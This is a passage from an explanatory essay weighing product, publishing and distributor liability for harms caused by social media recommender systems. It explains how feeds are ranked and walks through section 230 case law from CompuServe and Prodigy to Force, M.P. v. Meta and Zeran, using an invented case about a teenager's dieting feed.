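# Should liability for harm from recommender systems follow product law or publishing law?

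## How recommender systems work and what liability law asks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to it. TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X use recommender systems to produce personalised feeds, which are streams of items ordered for each user based on data about their behaviour. Netflix and Amazon use the same kind of software to suggest films and goods.

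People who say a feed injured them have begun to sue, but the law has no settled category for what they are suing over, so lawyers and judges reason by analogy. Some compare a recommender system to a defective product, others to an editor choosing what to print, a bookseller stocking shelves, or the owner of a building that has to meet safety rules. American courts are still choosing among these analogies. In July 2026, YouTube joined Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in appealing a Los Angeles jury's verdict in a lawsuit over social media addiction, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

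### From a pool of clips to an ordered feed

Companies keep many details of their systems secret, but the general design is public. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced it together from research papers, company statements and leaked Facebook documents. A more direct source is the code of X's "For You" feed, which the company's engineers put on the software-sharing site GitHub on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. X (2026) describes the system stage by stage in the description supplied with the code, updated in May.

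A large platform has too many posts to score every one for every user, so the first stage uses a fast, fairly crude method to select a few hundred candidates. X draws these from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search of the whole network. In that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second model does the same for each post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

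A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen responses, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to look, a block and a report. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, most such models base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Age, language and location help when a user is new, but the behavioural record soon matters much more. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the 20-second videos, leaves a record of over half a million interactions. Even so, the predictions are weak for any single item. On most platforms users engage with less than 1% of what the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan argues that the systems are accurate in the aggregate and that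 this gives them their power.

The third stage combines the predictions into one score. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that engineers set to reflect how much the company values that response, and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

In an invented example, two clips are candidates for the top of a feed, and the system predicts three responses to each. Which clip ranks first depends heavily on the weight given to each response.

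| | Watched to the end | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 10, 20 | Score with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Clip B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 0.59 |

With weights of 1, 10 and 20, clip A scores 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.0 and clip B scores 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.7, so B ranks first. With all the weights at 1, A ranks first, with 0.63 to B's 0.59. The clips and the user are the same in both cases, so the weights determine which clip the user sees, even though none of them refers to a clip's subject.

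Real weights have had effects of this kind. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions" that counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. The following year the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, and Narayanan suspects this rewarded posts that started arguments. X has described its formula and disclosed that a predicted block, mute or report carries a negative weight, but it has left out the values, so an outsider cannot work out from the description which of two posts would rank higher.

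In the fourth stage, ordering, the software sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top ones, with adjustments. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, for variety, and a last filter removes spam, violence and gore, so subject matter affects the result at this stage. It can also affect earlier stages, since a model may use a video's title and description to judge what it resembles, and some platforms demote posts that a classifier rates as likely hate speech. Narayanan infers from leaked documents that Facebook's engineers want the system to be neutral towards all content except what breaks the rules or comes close to it, and the system's design fits that inference.

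Finally, each response, or failure to respond, becomes training data for the system's next round of predictions. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what users watched rather than on their thumbs-up ratings, because they had far more data on watching. But a user who watches a clip in distress may leave the same record as one who watches it with pleasure.

How much engineers control these outcomes is debatable. Narayanan thinks they control very little, because the effects arise from millions of people and the software reacting to each other. But an episode in the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests they have more control. In early 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". The first successful version reduced the reach of objectionable posts, but people opened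 the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. Although Facebook could not foresee what any one user would see, it could measure the trade-off between harm and use, and it chose how to balance them.

### Four roles and a running case

Several parties contribute to what appears in a feed:

- The **software author** writes the recommender system or a part of it. This may be an outside vendor or an open-source developer.
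- The **deployer** puts the system into service, sets its goals and tunes it.
- The **platform** hosts users' content and shows it to other users.
- The **uploader** made or posted the content.

Among the largest companies, one firm usually fills the first three roles, so people tend to treat them as one in public debate. But different firms can fill them. For example, the model at the centre of X's ranking is adapted from Grok-1, which X's sister company xAI had released as open source.

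The following invented case, which later sections also use, separates the software vendor's role from the app's. A vendor writes ranking software. A video app licenses it, connects it to its own library of clips and tunes the weights. A 15-year-old user lingers on a few clips about dieting. The system records this, predicts that the user will linger on similar clips, and moves them up the feed. Users with a similar history have tended to watch more extreme material next, so the feed gradually moves from recipes to fasting to praise of starvation. After some months, the teenager is in hospital with an eating disorder.

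In this case, the vendor is the software author, the app company is both deployer and platform, and the people who made the clips are the uploaders. Nobody at either company wrote a rule that sends fasting videos to teenagers. Many of the clips may be lawful, in which case a suit against the uploaders would probably fail and the family's lawyers would pursue the two companies instead. The case doesn't specify whether anyone had warned the app company, because only some legal rules depend on that fact.

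### What a claimant has to prove

The family's claim would fall under tort law, which covers acts and omissions that wrongfully injure people or property. Most torts do not require an intention to harm. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, gives the example of a driver who is liable for causing a crash through inattention.

The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. In the running case, the two sides would argue about the company's conduct, including what the app's engineers knew or should have known about teenagers and dieting clips, and what a careful company would have done.

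Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can lose even if it took every precaution. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must show that the defendant was a commercial seller of the product, that the product was already defective when the defendant sold it, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification is that a business is often better able than an injured consumer to bear the loss or insure against it. The defect most relevant to a recommender system is a design defect, a flaw in the plan that affects every unit, and courts have their own tests for finding one. Each element is hard to apply to the dieting feed. Software that the app's operator licensed from a vendor and then retuned every week may not count as a "product" at all, and it is hard to say when anyone "sold" it to a teenager who paid nothing.

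Both kinds of claim require causation, which courts divide into two parts. The first is factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach or the product's defect. The second is proximate cause, which limits liability to harms that were foreseeable enough, and connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct, for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Suppose the family proves that the teenager would have stayed well without the feed. The vendor could still argue that its code was too remote from the hospitalization, because the app's tuning, the uploaders' choices and the teenager's own history all came between them.

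Publisher and distributor liability come from defamation law, a different part of tort law that covers false statements that damage a reputation. Under publisher liability, a newspaper that prints someone else's libel is liable as though it had made the statement itself, because it chose to publish it. Distributor liability applies to libraries and newsstands, which handle too many titles to read them all. They are liable for passing on a libel only if they knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement. In 1991 and 1995, two American courts had to decide which rule suited an online service.

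### CompuServe, Prodigy and section 230

CompuServe sold subscribers access to an "electronic library" of databases and forums. One forum carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which in April 1990 described a rival as a "new start-up scam". The rival sued CompuServe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), CompuServe had hired an independent company to run the forum, and that company had a contract with the newsletter's publisher. The publisher loaded each issue straight onto CompuServe's computers, so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. The court treated CompuServe like a newsstand and ruled in its favour because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements.

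Prodigy, a competing online service with at least two million subscribers, had marketed itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. In 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of criminal fraud, and the firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy answered that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. But it used software to screen postings for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of New York's Supreme Court, a trial court, held that these practices made Prodigy a publisher. Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores or libraries, but he found that Prodigy had lost that treatment through its "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control.

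The two rulings meant that a service that screened nothing was legally safer than one that tried to screen and missed something. Ain argued that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra risk, but Congress was not persuaded. Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" and, with Representative Ron Wyden, proposed the provision that became section 230 in 1996. The legislators who settled the final text wrote that one of its specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). The brokerage had already dropped its lawsuit in late October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995).

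The operative provision, section 230(c)(1), reads: "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." Courts read "provider or user of an interactive computer service" broadly enough to cover Google, Facebook and Amazon. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The statute also protects some software makers through its definition of software tools in section 230(f)(4).

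Courts read section 230(c)(1) as blocking a claim only if the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. In the case of the dieting clips, the app clearly meets the first condition, and most of the argument is over the other two. The text gives limited guidance on these. Congress was thinking of bulletin boards, and the first widely known large-scale recommender system, Amazon's, dates only from the late 1990s.

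### What the choice of analogy settles

If the app is a publisher, the family's complaint is about the clips and the decision to show them. The family would need to prove that publishing them was itself a legal wrong, which is hard when the clips are lawful. The app would invoke section 230(c)(1) and, if that failed, the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices from government interference.

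If the app is treated as a distributor, liability depends on what the company behind it knew or had reason to know. A letter from a worried doctor six months before the teenager fell ill could decide the case. Without such evidence, the company's defence is that it had no reason to know.

If the feed is treated as a product, such a letter matters much less, because the family would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would have to identify a defect in the ranking system and connect it to the illness. The companies would reply that a feed is not a product, or that the clips caused the harm, not the design.

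Building law sets standards that the operator must meet before anyone is hurt. Under this approach, an inspector could act against the app's operator before the teenager was harmed, and the operator would defend itself by showing that it had met the standard.

The vendor's position differs most between the two kinds of claim. It neither hosted nor chose the clips, so it has little role in a publishing claim, and it would seldom know enough about particular clips to be liable as a distributor. In a product claim, the vendor is the maker of the component that the family says was defective, and it could be the first defendant named.

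## The case for treating recommendation as publishing

Publishing has been the most successful analogy in American appeals courts. Its defenders argue that publishers have always chosen other people's material, put it in order and promoted some of it over the rest, and that a personalised feed does the same for more items and more readers. On this view, a complaint that a feed showed somebody the wrong thing is a complaint about publication, and section 230(c)(1) bars it when the material came from someone else.

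Three federal appeals courts developed most of this reasoning between 2019 and 2025. In each case the company asked for dismissal at the outset, so the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decided only whether the law allowed the claim, without hearing evidence about how the feed worked.

### Force v. Facebook

Between 2014 and 2016, Hamas attackers killed four Americans in Israel and seriously wounded a fifth. Victims and relatives sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allows damages claims against those who aid terrorists. According to the Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), they alleged that Hamas leaders openly kept pages on Facebook against its rules, and that Facebook's software had put Hamas posts into the attackers' newsfeeds. The complaint said that Hamas posts had urged car-ramming attacks at light rail stations before a driver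 killed a three-month-old baby at a Jerusalem station, but it identified no particular post for the man who stabbed Taylor Force.

The families argued that Facebook was not acting as a publisher, because its algorithms matched Hamas with the people most likely to be interested in it. Judge Christopher Droney, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. The statute does not define "publisher", so Droney used the word's ordinary meaning, which includes "one that makes public". He placed giving Hamas a forum and carrying its message to interested readers in the "heartland" of that meaning. In his view, the matching did not make Facebook any less a publisher, because any arrangement of material matches it to somebody. An item on a homepage reaches more readers than one elsewhere on the site, and websites had long chosen what to show by a visitor's location and language. Facebook's software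 might make more and closer matches, but Droney thought that withdrawing protection from publishers once they became especially good at publishing would turn the statute "upside down".

Facebook could still have lost if it had helped to create or develop the posts, which meant contributing materially to what made them unlawful. In earlier cases, LeadClick had done so by giving advertisers specific instructions on editing the fake news they used to sell weight-loss products, and Roommates.com by making people looking for shared housing answer discriminatory questions from ready-made menus. Facebook had not edited the Hamas posts or suggested edits, and its software applied the same criteria to any post, "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers".

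The ruling depends less on neutrality than that phrase suggests. Droney added in a footnote that a platform may demote or block content it finds objectionable without losing its protection. He emphasized that the families had not plausibly alleged that Facebook boosted terrorist material primarily because of its subject. They also argued on appeal that the algorithms were "designed to radicalize", but the court refused to consider this claim because it was not in their complaint.

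Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events. He compared them to an acquaintance who reads everything you have published, telephones to say you would get on with another author, and passes on her contact details and links to her work. You might call that acquaintance a matchmaker, but hardly the publisher of her work. Katzmann argued from the text that section 230 bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher" of specific information that someone else provided, and does not cover everything else a publishing company does. When Facebook suggests a group, it sends its own message that this user will like the group, and it helps to build a network of people. Facebook could stop making these suggestions without changing any posts.

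The majority answered the telephone example in a footnote, reasoning that section 230 covers online services and the acquaintance is not one. This answers the example itself but does not address its underlying point about what the word "publisher" means.

The judges also disagreed about the statute's history. Katzmann argued that in 1996 Congress was concerned with children and indecent material, while Droney pointed to the statute's findings, in which Congress praised the internet's growth under light regulation. Jeff Kosseff (2019) replied to Katzmann's account in *Correcting the Record on Section 230's Legislative History*, published on the blog of Eric Goldman, a law professor and one of the firmest defenders of the publishing model. In his introduction, Goldman accused Katzmann of skewing the story to fit his own views. The history matters less than this dispute suggests, because Katzmann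 himself accepted that Congress had chosen broad words.

His dissent was also limited. He agreed with the other two judges that Facebook was immune for the algorithm that places posts in the newsfeed. He would also have left it immune for the algorithm that recommends videos, because the complaint described it only thinly. He thought terrorism claims were unusual because most tort claims that people might bring over an algorithm, such as defamation, arise from the act of publishing itself. Goldman's *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook* called the idea that algorithms fall outside section 230 "nonsensical from the outset".

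### Dyroff v. Ultimate Software

Less than three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled on the kind of suggestion that Katzmann would have left unprotected. Experience Project was a website where anonymous users joined groups with names such as "I like dogs" and "I Love Heroin". The site's software analysed their posts and recommended other groups. According to Judge Dorothy Nelson's opinion in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc* (2019), Wesley Greer had become addicted to opioids after a doctor overprescribed painkillers for a sports injury. He asked in a heroin group where he could buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida, and the site emailed him when a dealer posted in the same group. On 18 August 2015, Greer bought what he thought was heroin from the dealer. It contained fentanyl, and he died the next day.

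His mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, sued the company that ran the site. Her lawyers argued that the recommendations and alerts involved subjective, editorial decisions about users, which made the company itself a provider of content. Nelson rejected this argument, writing that recommendations and notifications are "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others" and "not content in and of themselves". Greer and the dealer had written the posts, and the site had not required either to mention drugs. Describing the software's work as editorial therefore helped the defendant, because section 230 protects editing other people's material. Nelson also agreed with the trial judge that the company owed Greer no duty of care, a ground that does not depend on section 230.

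### M.P. v. Meta

In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, was present, and she sued Meta under the initials M.P. Her lawyers relied mainly on product law, arguing that Facebook's ranking system was a defective product, designed to send divisive material to the people most likely to respond to it, and that it had radicalised Roof.

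Judge Barbara Keenan, writing for the Fourth Circuit majority in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (Keenan and Rushing, 2025), disregarded the product label and asked what M.P. would have to prove. The same court had once rejected Amazon's section 230 defence in a suit over a defective product, because the claim depended on the product itself and not on what anyone had written about it. M.P. could not separate her claim from content in this way. To show that the ranking system was unreasonably dangerous, she would have to show that it favoured one type of content over another. Keenan classed that as a complaint about a publisher's decisions, which decided the section 230 issue. As a second ground, the majority held that M.P. had not plausibly connected Roof's use of Facebook with the murders.

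Keenan compared Facebook to a newspaper. Editors put the stories they expect to sell the paper at the top of the front page, and the newspaper is still a publisher even though it wants to attract readers. In her view, Facebook likewise remained a publisher when it pursued engagement and used software to do so.

Rushing agreed about the feed but not about the "Groups You Should Join" feature. She accepted that displaying a post prominently implies recommending it, and that this is part of editing. But she reasoned that the words "You Should Join", displayed with the name of a hate group, were Facebook's own, so a court could hold the company liable for them without treating it as the publisher of another person's information. Keenan replied that M.P. had never alleged that Roof saw those words or joined a group because of them, and the majority left the question open. Rushing would have let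 the negligence claims about group recommendations continue. She would still have dismissed the strict product liability claim, because South Carolina allows such claims only by a product's user or consumer, and M.P. did not claim to be either.

None of the six judges in *Force* and *M.P.* would have allowed a claim that rested only on the order of posts in a feed. They disagreed about suggestions that a platform makes in its own words or that connect people to each other. Even so, Goldman, in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, described the *M.P.* ruling as "a temporary rally in the long-term decline" of the statute. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025). The refusal ended the lawsuit but did not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

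### The question the Supreme Court did not answer

M.P.'s lawyers reminded the justices in their *MP v Meta Petition Reply* (2025) that the Court had already thought the issue worth reviewing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users likely to be interested in them. The Court agreed to decide whether section 230 protects services when they make targeted recommendations of other people's material, or only when they perform traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to display or withdraw it.

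In May 2023 the Court disposed of the case in a short unsigned opinion. On the same day it ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a suit over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul, that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the platforms aided and abetted the attack. The Gonzalez family's allegations were much the same, so their complaint seemed to state little, if any, plausible claim. The justices therefore saw no need to decide whether section 230 would have blocked it, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

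That court faced the issue again in April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage hateful content and that posts on it had incited violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Judges Ryan Nelson (not the Judge Nelson who wrote *Dyroff*) and Marsha Berzon (2026) joined in dismissing the suit under section 230, but each wrote a separate opinion doubting the precedents that required dismissal. The lawyers Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) quoted both opinions in the Daily Journal article *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. Berzon would have limited "publisher" to deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, excluding activities that "promote or recommend" it. Nelson wrote that courts had "overread" the statute, and preferred the old distinction between publishers and distributors.

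Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, accused the panel of judicial activism. The trial judge had ruled on the statute of limitations, and the appeals court itself asked for briefs on section 230. The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case, which Meta was opposing in June, according to Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The publishing model in the Ninth Circuit therefore depends on precedent that two of the last three judges to apply it would have decided differently.

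### Why its defenders say ordering cannot be split from hosting

The publishing model also has a practical defence that does not depend on dictionary definitions. The most detailed recent version is the *Amici Curiae Brief of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2026), which SIIA and CCIA, two trade groups for software and internet companies, filed in August with New York's highest court. The case, *Patterson v. Meta*, concerns a mass shooting in Buffalo. Ahuja, Brennan and colleagues reported in *A win for online speech in Patterson v. Meta* that a lower appeals court had already ruled for the platforms.

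The argument starts from the volume of uploads, which the associations put at more than 20 million videos a day on YouTube and more than 300 million photographs a day on Facebook. No user could look through that much material, and no staff could sort it by hand. A service that hosts it has to put something first, and in effect recommends whatever it puts there. If immunity covered hosting a post but not its position, anyone harmed by the post could sue over its position instead, and the immunity would protect nothing. Droney had likewise argued in *Force* that a service would lose its protection simply by organising and displaying what its users supplied.

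The associations cite section 230(f)(4), which defines software tools to include those that filter, choose and organise content. This suggests that Congress knew in 1996 that services would sort material by software. The associations also argue that the sorting expresses human judgements that differ between companies. Instagram, for example, declines to recommend accounts that mainly repost other people's work, however much a user might engage with them. YouTube promotes sources it considers reliable on news, medicine and personal finance.

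In these examples, somebody at the company adopted a policy and could explain it, so the editorial description fits well. It fits less well when a model predicts that one teenager will linger on one clip, because nobody at the company has formed a view about either. The associations reply that the engineers made the judgement in advance, when they chose the signals and the weights.

In *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology news site Techdirt, recalls that people in the 2000s complained of information overload and wished for software that would find what they wanted. Netflix, which then mailed DVDs to its customers, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its recommendations by 10%.

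Masnick's main concern is the cost of litigation. He regards a recommendation as an opinion protected by the First Amendment, so he expects suits over recommendations to fail in the end with or without section 230. The statute allows them to be dismissed early and cheaply. Without it, he argues, large companies would pay their lawyers and carry on, while small sites and individuals could not afford to defend a case long enough to win. This argument depends on courts accepting his reading of the First Amendment. If they do not, some of the suits he calls vexatious would succeed without section 230, and the statute would affect the outcome of cases as well as their cost.

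The argument from volume is correct that a host must use some order, and an immunity that excluded every kind of order would be nearly worthless. But that doesn't mean every kind needs the same protection. Congress could protect a feed that lists followed accounts by date, or results that a user has searched for, and exclude an order based on predicted responses. Katzmann and Rushing drew a different line, between ordering posts and sending a message about them, which would leave most feeds immune.

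Defenders can answer that date order is of little use on a service that draws from its whole library, as TikTok does, and that judges would struggle to say which methods are acceptable. Screening is also a difficulty, because moving a harmful post down moves the posts below it up. A separate provision, section 230(c)(2), protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material but does not address the posts that replace it.

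### An editor's freedom without an editor's liability

One objection to Keenan's comparison with a front page is that a newspaper is liable for a reader's libellous letter if it prints it, so Facebook should be able to claim an editor's freedom only if it also answers for what it selects. The judge in the Prodigy case thought in 1995 that editorial control and liability belonged together. The New York appeals court in *Patterson* remarked that section 230 and the First Amendment together could amount to "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" in the platforms' favour, though it ruled for them.

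Part of the reply is that Congress deliberately separated publishing from a publisher's liability. Section 230 spares online services that liability for what other people supply, without denying that they publish, because a newspaper can read its letters page before printing and a service such as Prodigy could not read every message. Keenan wrote that any change is for Congress, not judges, to make. That settles what a court should do, but it doesn't answer the objection that the arrangement is unfair.

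The associations respond to the charge of unfairness by arguing that the two protections cover different things. On their account, the First Amendment protects the selection as a whole, which is the platform's own expression, while section 230 protects the platform from liability for the individual posts, which nobody would take to be its views. They rely on the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and reject the Third Circuit's contrary conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). But a newspaper also selects other people's letters, and it can be held liable for each one it publishes.

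The defenders also reply that the uploader remains liable. Section 230 does not bar claims against the person who made the material, and it has no effect on federal criminal law. The dealer who sold Greer the fentanyl pleaded guilty in 2017. When a named person with money commits libel, suing that person may give the victim most of what a claim against the platform would have given.

Suing the person who posted the content works less well in the cases described here. Experience Project deliberately collected no names, telephone numbers or addresses, so an injured user might have had nobody to sue. Hamas is unlikely to pay damages. And when the complaint is about a sequence of posts, suing the uploaders is a poor substitute for suing the platform, because each uploader made one item and none chose the sequence.

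Still, accepting the objection would help injured users less than it seems. An editor is liable for printing something unlawful, such as a libel, but a magazine that ran lawful articles about dieting would seldom owe anything to a reader who became ill after reading them. If courts held platforms fully liable as editors, the family in the running case might gain nothing, even though people defamed by a post would gain a great deal.

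### The dieting clips under this model

In that case, a video app's feed led a 15-year-old from recipes to praise of starvation. The family's lawyers might argue that the feed was a defective product or that the company was negligent. A judge who followed Keenan would look at what they had to prove and find that their case depended on the feed having shown too many clips about fasting and too few about other things. None of the company's weights is tied to a subject, so the system would also count as neutral in Droney's sense.

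The judge would dismiss the suit before the company had to hand over any documents, so the family would not learn what the company's engineers knew or whether they had tried safer weights. A doctor's warning letter would make no difference, because courts that follow the Fourth Circuit's 1997 ruling in *Zeran v. America Online* grant immunity regardless of what the service knew.

A few changes to the facts would help the family. If the app had displayed a message urging the teenager to join a fasting group, Katzmann and Rushing would treat the message as the company's own. If the company's staff had coached uploaders to make the clips more extreme, the company would resemble LeadClick. And if the app had boosted starvation clips primarily because of their subject, the family's lawyers could argue the question that *Force* left open.

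The vendor's protection is less certain than the app's. Section 230 covers some makers of software that chooses and organises content, but only if they provide or enable multiple users' access to a server. A firm whose ranking code runs inside another company's app might not qualify. The app company would then be immune even though it tuned the feed, while the vendor would have to rely on the First Amendment or argue that it was too far removed from the injury to be liable.

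The family would gain little by suing the uploaders. Even if one clip was unlawful, its uploader could argue that that clip alone did not put anyone in hospital.

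## The case for treating platforms as distributors

Defenders of the distributor model would treat a platform like a bookseller or a newsstand, as a court treated CompuServe in 1991. A platform would lose its defence if it ignored a clear warning, but it would not have to check every post in advance. American courts have since barred people injured online from suing platforms as distributors, while the European Union has made a version of the model its general rule.

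### Why a bookseller need not read every book

The Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the owner knew what was in it, and a court had sentenced one owner to jail. Justice William Brennan wrote the opinion reversing the conviction. He reasoned that an owner who could be punished for obscene books he hadn't read would stock only books he had inspected. Then "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden", because customers would lose lawful books along with obscene ones.

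The city had compared its ordinance to food and drug laws, which hold sellers liable however careful they have been. Brennan accepted that a legislature may treat a grocer this way, but he would not extend the rule to booksellers, because the Constitution protects the distribution of books and gives no similar protection to food. Anyone who wants strict product liability for a platform's feed therefore has to explain why the law should treat it like food rather than like books.

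The city also argued that booksellers would simply lie about what they knew. Brennan replied that a court could infer knowledge from the circumstances, even if no witness had seen the owner reading the book. He left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but thought the reasoning protected very little, since a legislature could add a knowledge requirement to its censorship law and prosecutors would easily meet it. The rule's protection does depend on what counts as knowledge, and the same problem arises with platforms.

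For libel, the standard statement of the rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American common law (main provisions reproduced in Yale Law Tech, 2021). Under section 578, someone who repeats a libel is as liable as the original publisher. Section 581 makes an exception for a person who "only delivers or transmits" it. That person is liable only if he "knows or has reason to know of its defamatory character".

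"Reason to know" means having information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer the fact. The Restatement distinguishes this from "should know", which applies to people with a duty to find out. A bookseller who has received a letter about the libel on page 40 has reason to know of it, but one who never opened the book does not, even if ten minutes' reading would have revealed it.

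Other countries have stricter versions of distributor liability. In Australia, according to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), the distributor must prove that it did not know of the libel, had no reason to suspect it, and was not ignorant through negligence. It may lose the defence if the material stays online after someone has complained.

### Zeran v. America Online

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The post listed "Ken" as the contact and gave the home phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post. More advertisements followed over the next few days, and he kept calling AOL. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and he could not change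 his number because he ran his business from it.

Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen out the later ones. His lawyers argued that section 230 protects a service only from being treated as a publisher, and that AOL was liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson assumed that Zeran had met the requirements for distributor liability but still ruled for AOL. He reasoned that defamation law treats everyone who takes part in publication as a publisher, so distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability". A service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to leave the post up, edit it or withdraw it, which is a publisher's decision.

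Wilkinson also thought liability after notice would defeat the statute's purposes. A service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgement. Because it would be liable for leaving a post up but never for taking it down, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. It would also have a reason to stop screening posts, because screening would give it the knowledge that made it liable.

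The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal in June 1998, and many other courts adopted Wilkinson's reading, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*. The plaintiff in *Doe v. AOL* (2001) relied on the rule in section 581 and lost in the Florida Supreme Court on the same ground.

Wilkinson's practical argument looks weaker in light of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress later passed in 1998. Under that act, a host keeps its protection against copyright claims, which section 230 does not cover, if it promptly removes infringing material after a proper notice. Large platforms have operated under that rule ever since, so complaints do not create the "impossible burden" Wilkinson predicted, at least for copyright. Libel complaints are harder to assess because deciding whether an accusation of fraud is false may take a trial, while a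 film studio can usually show that it owns a film.

### Thomas's reading of the statute

In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to hear *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, a dispute between two makers of security software. Justice Clarence Thomas (2020) agreed with the refusal but added a statement arguing that the lower courts had misread section 230. The statement is not binding, but it revived the argument for treating platforms as distributors.

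Thomas's best point comes from comparing two neighbouring provisions. Section 230(c)(2), which covers the removal of objectionable material, provides that no service "shall be held liable". Congress could have used the same words in section 230(c)(1) if it had wanted to protect distributors as well as publishers. Instead it wrote that no service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker". He added that the Prodigy ruling, which Congress was trying to overturn, had used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms.

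He also pointed out that the same Act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it. He argued that it would be odd for Congress to impose distributor liability in one part of an Act and silently abolish it in another. This is less persuasive, because section 230 expressly preserves enforcement of that criminal provision. Congress could have kept the provision and still meant to end distributor liability in ordinary tort suits. Thomas also conceded that a leading textbook had called distributors "secondary publishers", which gives some support to Wilkinson's reading of "publisher".

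Eugene Volokh, a law professor, found Thomas's argument forceful in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*, although he preferred broad immunity as policy and thought the statute's text could support it. He disagreed with Thomas's further suggestion that the immunity does not cover claims about a site's design, because deciding how to organise a newspaper is part of publishing one. In *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, Goldman objected to the substance of Thomas's statement and to his writing it without hearing argument on the question.

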